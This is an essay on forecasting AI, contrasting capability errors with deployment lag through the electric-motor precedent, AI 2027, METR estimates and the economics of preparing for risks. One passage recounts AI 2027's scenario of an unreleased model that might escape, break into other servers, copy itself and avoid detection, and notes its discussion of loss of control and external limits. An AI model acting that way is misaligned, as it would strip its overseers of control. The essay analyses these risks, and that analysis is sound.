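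A forecaster can be good at predicting capability and bad at predicting its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published an essay predicting what AI would be like in 2026. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) call the essay's technical predictions "eerily accurate" but find that its predictions about society mostly pointed the wrong way. Kokotajlo has conceded the latter point.

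### Outcomes that need wide use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the main case for expecting a long deployment lag in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which still transformed economies. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because a new ability has to pass through several stages first. This table combines their stages with the measures and obstacles in Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, and extends an example about lawyers from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship:

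| Stage | Example | Measured by | Slowed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A better language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation | A legal research tool that uses the model | Trials of how much it helps | Unreliable results |
| Early adoption | Some lawyers use the tool | Surveys | Time to learn, safety |
| Adaptation | Law firms change their staffing and fees | Economic statistics | Organisation, laws, customs |

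A forecast's threshold usually lies at the end of the innovation stage, when a product does the job reliably. Unreliability is therefore a capability problem even in this account, and only adoption and adaptation count as deployment lag.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities keep advancing rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor an impressive one should change whether people agree with them. They also warn against counting access as use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. In American Medical Association surveys, 11% of doctors in 2023 and 12% in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis.

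Narayanan's slides show the same gap at work. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If it saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by 0.125 to 0.875%. The estimate is based on 2024 surveys, and use has grown since. But in October 2026, Marketplace's *Is AI solving the right problems for consumers?* (2026) reported that most consumers were still using free chatbots to search the web and did not run AI agents.

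### The electric motor in factories

The usual precedent is the electric motor, which the economic historian Paul David studied to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. Motors then spread through American factories as follows:

| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | Under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
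| 1904 | 11% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The figures up to 1904 come from David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, and the later ones from David and Wright (1999), *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Homes adopted electricity no faster, and according to David (1990), only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899.

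In a factory of the 1890s, one large steam engine or water wheel turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Owners first used electric motors to turn sections of the old shafts, which saved little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Engineers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use light single-storey buildings that did not have to hold up heavy shafts, and stop one department without stopping the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the whole change to 1880–1930.

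Owners waited because it did not pay to scrap a factory that still worked. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929, when firms were building new electric factories, it grew by more than 5% a year, and the growth rate rose in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Deployment lag explains only part of this delay. David and Wright found that electrification sped up only after 1914 to 1917, when electricity prices fell substantially. If the threshold includes cost, motors may not have reached it for most factories until then, and they supplied more than half of factory power within about five years. After the United States cut off mass immigration from Europe, real industrial wages were also 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier, which gave owners a new reason to save labour. To predict this timing, a forecaster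 in 1900 who understood motors perfectly would still have had to foresee a war and an immigration law.

The figures from 1899 onwards lie close to a logistic curve with its midpoint in 1919 and a growth rate, k, of about 0.15 a year. On that curve, going from 10% to 50% takes about fifteen years. The rise in American businesses' use of AI from 18% to 22% in eight months implies a k of about 0.38, two and a half times as fast. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI in another three and a half years. But the survey counts a firm as a user if it uses AI for anything. If use is measured by share of working hours instead, starting from the 2024 figures, it would take nine to fourteen years to reach half at the same pace.

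### Why AI might spread faster than motors

One reply to the comparison is that software needs no new factories. A firm can try a new model the day it is released, using computers it already owns. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new abilities now reach users instantly, and that this has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

The personal computer is a useful test of this reply, because it needed no new buildings either. David describes how firms put general-purpose computers on people's desks in the 1980s and left the organisation of work much as it was. Staff produced better-looking documents but also spent time on formats, file storage and repairs that a typed letter had never needed. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Part of the explanation was that there were few computers. They provided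 0.56% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% in 1990.

Another reply is that AI may do its own integration. Redesigning a firm's work takes skilled people, and an AI system that could do it would remove the main cause of the lag. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that developers can pay people to record their work and train AI on the recordings, and has yet to hear a reason why AI could not do everything that people do, including managing other AIs. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens adds that gradual early effects do not show that a technology will keep behaving like earlier ones.

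People still do much of the work of integrating AI into firms. OpenAI, for instance, sends its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Some obstacles would remain however capable the software became. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks, because many organisations would have to agree to replace it. In law, a firm that drafts arguments faster may only lead its opponents to do the same. But if AI does learn to integrate itself, most of the delay in deploying it at ordinary firms would disappear, and even growth forecasts would depend mainly on capability.

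The third reply is that AI companies' revenue has grown faster than surveys of firms suggest. The surveys may still be right, because a few heavy users can provide most of the revenue. At an annual rate, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue equals about 0.2% of American GDP, too little to change national growth by itself. If that revenue tripled every year for three years, it would equal about 6%, which would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI's effects will take decades.

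### Outcomes that need few users

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional AI developer, OpenBrain, that is the first and most important user of its own models. OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research. The story expresses this speedup as a multiplier, where 1.5 means that a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it.

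| Date in the story | Model | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |

OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, partly because of its dangers and partly because it wants the model for its own research, so no customer has to learn to use it and no other firm has to reorganise. In the same story, the US Department of Defense wants OpenBrain's AI but integrates it slowly because of bureaucracy and procurement rules. OpenBrain's staff, by contrast, write software for a living, know the model and control the computers it runs on.

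A developer that runs thousands of copies of a model on its own research has already deployed it, even though outsiders cannot use it. This is a gap in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that benefits and risks arise when a company deploys AI, not when it develops it.

There is now some evidence of this from a real company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which implies a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone (2^0.8). Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They had earlier judged that overall progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario.

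Their forecasts moved much earlier in response. They track the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave an even chance of reaching it before 2029. In November all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

METR's estimate concerns one company and depends partly on an index of benchmark scores, which can rise faster than useful ability. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published version. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 at under 50%. The forecasts have also moved a good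 deal before. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for an easier milestone, the automation of programming, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 between late 2025 and April 2026. These revisions concerned what AI can do, not how quickly customers will adopt it.

Cyberattacks need few users too. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. In October 2026 one group used ChatGPT to build a complete attack on the Chrome browser in six days, and claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it. But the damage from such an attack depends on how quickly other people repair their systems. Hospitals, schools and power grids that are slow to adopt AI for office work may also be slow to adopt it for defence. Slow diffusion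 therefore makes a growth forecast less likely to come true and a forecast of serious cyber damage more likely.

Biological attacks are harder to classify. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker also needs materials, special equipment and practical skill, which a chatbot cannot provide. A forecast that AI will give a would-be attacker useful advice needs much less to come true than a forecast that the attacker will succeed. If the attacker has good advice but cannot do the laboratory work, the second forecast is a capability error.

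People could lose control of an AI system that has no customers. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped, might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but the team does not know whether it would try. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep control without a scientific breakthrough, because many of the limits on an AI system can be placed outside it, where it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Those limits help only if developers apply them to the models they use themselves.

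### What can slow a laboratory down

*AI 2027* itself describes an important limit on how much AI programmers speed up progress. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million programmers. Yet progress is only four times as fast as without AI. By the formula that explained the small rise in software releases, a fourfold gain from almost instant programming means that the other work, such as running experiments and deciding what to try, took about a quarter of the total time before AI.

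The multiplier also applies only to better methods, which account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, a fourfold speedup in methods makes overall progress 2.5 times as fast (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1). Shortages of chips or electricity could reduce the speedup further. These limits delay the next model, so a forecast that fails because of them is a capability error.

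Human review and security rules delay the use of a model that already works. In the story, people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one. If they need three days and insist on checking everything, OpenBrain can use only a third of Agent-3's output. OpenBrain avoids this by having Agent-2 do much of the checking, which is faster but requires people to trust Agent-2. Security rules also slow the work when they restrict who may use the model or cut it off from the internet.

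Deliberate pauses can be much longer. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is conditional on nobody slowing down on purpose, much as the American fusion plan of 1976 was conditional on funding. If governments or companies stop training before a model reaches the threshold, the forecast fails, but the failure is little evidence about the forecasters' technical judgement. If a company finishes the model and then decides not to use it, even internally, that is a deployment error. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. OpenAI's known pauses in 2026 lasted weeks or months, whereas factories took decades to adopt motors.

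### Forecasters who expect AI to stall

If AI stops improving before it reaches a forecast's threshold, the forecast will be a capability error regardless of customer demand. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has long argued that models trained mainly to predict text cannot learn how the physical world works or plan as people do. He also argues that a model that writes one word at a time will go increasingly wrong as small errors accumulate. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that neural networks fail in unfamiliar situations and need to be combined with systems that follow explicit rules.

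The best evidence for them is that AI still needs supervision. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quotes the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI cannot perform a single job from 2022 "end-to-end", not even translation or customer support. There is also still a very large gap between the tasks that models complete half the time and those they complete almost always. Narayanan's slides suggest that progress might slow because models have already learned what they can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as driverless cars had to. If so, slow adoption would also delay capability, because models would get less practice.

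The strongest evidence against a stall comes from mathematics. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported in late November 2026 that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, so a computer can check it, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, it shows that errors need not accumulate when a program can catch them. The combination of Claude and Lean is also a hybrid of a neural network and a system of explicit rules, which Marcus recommended.

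AI progress in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the work, now looks unlikely to stall in the near future. For work that is hard to check, such as managing a project or advising a client, the sceptics could still be right.

### One capability date, two lags

Suppose that in 2028 AI becomes able to do the work of a good research engineer. One forecaster expects an AI company to automate most of its own research a year later. Another expects AI to raise economic growth once half of all work uses it, and allows the fifteen years that motors took to go from about a tenth to half of factory power. The formula for dates then gives:

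laboratory automation: 2028 + 1 = 2029

economic growth: 2028 + 15 = 2043

If both lags could be half or twice as long as expected, errors about the lag could move the laboratory date by a year at most, while the growth date could fall anywhere between 2035 and 2058. A four-year error about capability would move both dates by four years, which is far more than the lag could move the laboratory date but much less than it could move the growth date.

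The formula for probabilities gives the same result. Suppose the AI has a 40% chance of arriving in 2028, a 30% chance of arriving in 2032, and a 30% chance of arriving after 2035. The laboratory's lag is still one year, and the economy's lag has a 30% chance of being five years and a 70% chance of being fifteen. Both forecasts are for the end of 2035.

| | Laboratory automation | Economic growth |
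|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached by 2035 | 70% | 70% |
| Use by 2035, given the threshold | 100% | 17% |
| Forecast comes true | 70% | 12% |
| Capability error | 30% | 30% |
| Deployment error | 0% | 58% |

The growth forecast comes true only if the AI arrives in 2028 (a 40% chance) and the lag is five years (a 30% chance), so its overall chance is 12%. Knowing that the AI will arrive in 2028 would raise this to 30%, and knowing that the lag will be five years would raise it to 40%. The growth forecaster would therefore gain more from knowing the lag, while the laboratory forecaster needs to know only the capability date.

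A possible pause changes the laboratory result only a little. Suppose there is a 30% chance that, once the AI exists, a government or the company itself delays its use by five years. With that delay, automation still arrives by 2035 if the AI came in 2028, but not if it came in 2032. The chance of success falls from 70% to 61%, and the 9-point drop is deployment error. The two kinds of error would be equally likely only if a pause were certain.

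The example treats the two lags as independent, but they may not be. If the automated laboratory quickly produces AI that can integrate itself into ordinary firms, the fifteen-year lag becomes unlikely, and the chance that the growth forecast comes true could rise towards 40%. People who expect very fast growth usually assume a link like this, so their growth forecasts depend on capability twice, once for the AI to be built and again for it to spread quickly.

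### The cost of being early and the cost of being late

A forecast can be too early, expecting an event sooner than it comes, or too late, expecting it later than it comes. When an outcome depends on wide use, a forecast that is too early mainly wastes money. Debt issued for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October 2026, five times the total for 2023, according to a November Federal Reserve report cited in Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*. If customers take ten years longer to adopt AI than lenders expect, many of the chips will be obsolete before they have paid for themselves. People can also lose careers, as would have happened if hospitals had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists.

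Forecasts that set dates too early can also discredit later ones. David uses the term "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness of old age, for enthusiasts' tendency to see the distant future clearly but the obstacles just ahead poorly. When their predictions don't come true on time, he argues, other people overreact and dismiss the technology as hype.

A forecast that puts wide use too late does less harm, because surveys, prices and employment figures would show AI spreading for years before it had transformed most jobs. The harm from errors about wide use also varies by country. The Indian Express' *The AI challenge* (2026) cites a World Bank estimate that generative AI could automate much of the work in 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. In a poorer country, a premature warning of mass unemployment could divert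 money from the electricity, internet access and training that would help people use AI.

When an outcome needs few users, forecasting it too late is usually a worse error than forecasting it too early. Automated research could begin inside one company without appearing in any survey, and the public might learn of it only from the models it produced. An attack or a loss of control might also be impossible to reverse.

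Preparing too early also has drawbacks, which Kapoor and Narayanan describe. Restrictions on releasing models burden companies and lawful users as well as attackers. They are also hard to enforce, because AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer *resilience*, which means helping society withstand and recover from attacks, for example by finding and repairing software faults and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

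A simple rule shows when preparation is worthwhile. If p is the chance of the harm, L the loss it would cause, r the share of that loss the preparation prevents and C its cost, preparing pays when:

p × r × L > C

Suppose an AI-driven attack on hospitals and power grids would cost $500 billion. Better defences that cost $10 billion and prevent a fifth of the loss pay for themselves if the chance of the attack is above 10%. A licensing system for AI models that costs $150 billion and prevents half the loss pays for itself only if the chance is above 60%. Cheap measures are therefore easier to justify when nobody agrees on the date. But this rule gives no clear answer if the loss is the permanent end of human control, because that loss is so large that even a small chance of it would justify almost any cost. The question is then whether the chance is small or close to zero, which the history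 of motors and cargo ships cannot settle.

Mowshowitz similarly considers a plan bad if it assumes that superintelligence cannot arrive in 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback.

### Physical technologies and software

Most of the failed forecasts from the postwar decades concerned machines that had to be built one at a time. Making Concorde cheap to fly would have required a new aircraft. An AI model that is too expensive or unreliable may be replaced by a better one within weeks, and every customer can use the new model at once. A capability error of a few per cent is therefore likely to last much longer for an aircraft than for software.

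AI differs less from physical technology than it seems to, because heavy use of AI needs chips, buildings and power stations, which must earn enough to cover the debt that pays for them. The comparison is also fair for deployment delays unrelated to manufacturing, such as those caused by liability, permits, training and the reorganisation of work. The best precedents for these delays are the personal computer, driverless cars and automated radiology, because they combine software with organisations that change slowly.

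Automated research has no such precedent. The nuclear submarine is the closest older case, because it had one determined buyer that put it into service as soon as it worked. But submarines did not design better submarines, and, as Thompson notes, cars did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because they think obstacles outside the software would still hold it back. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.
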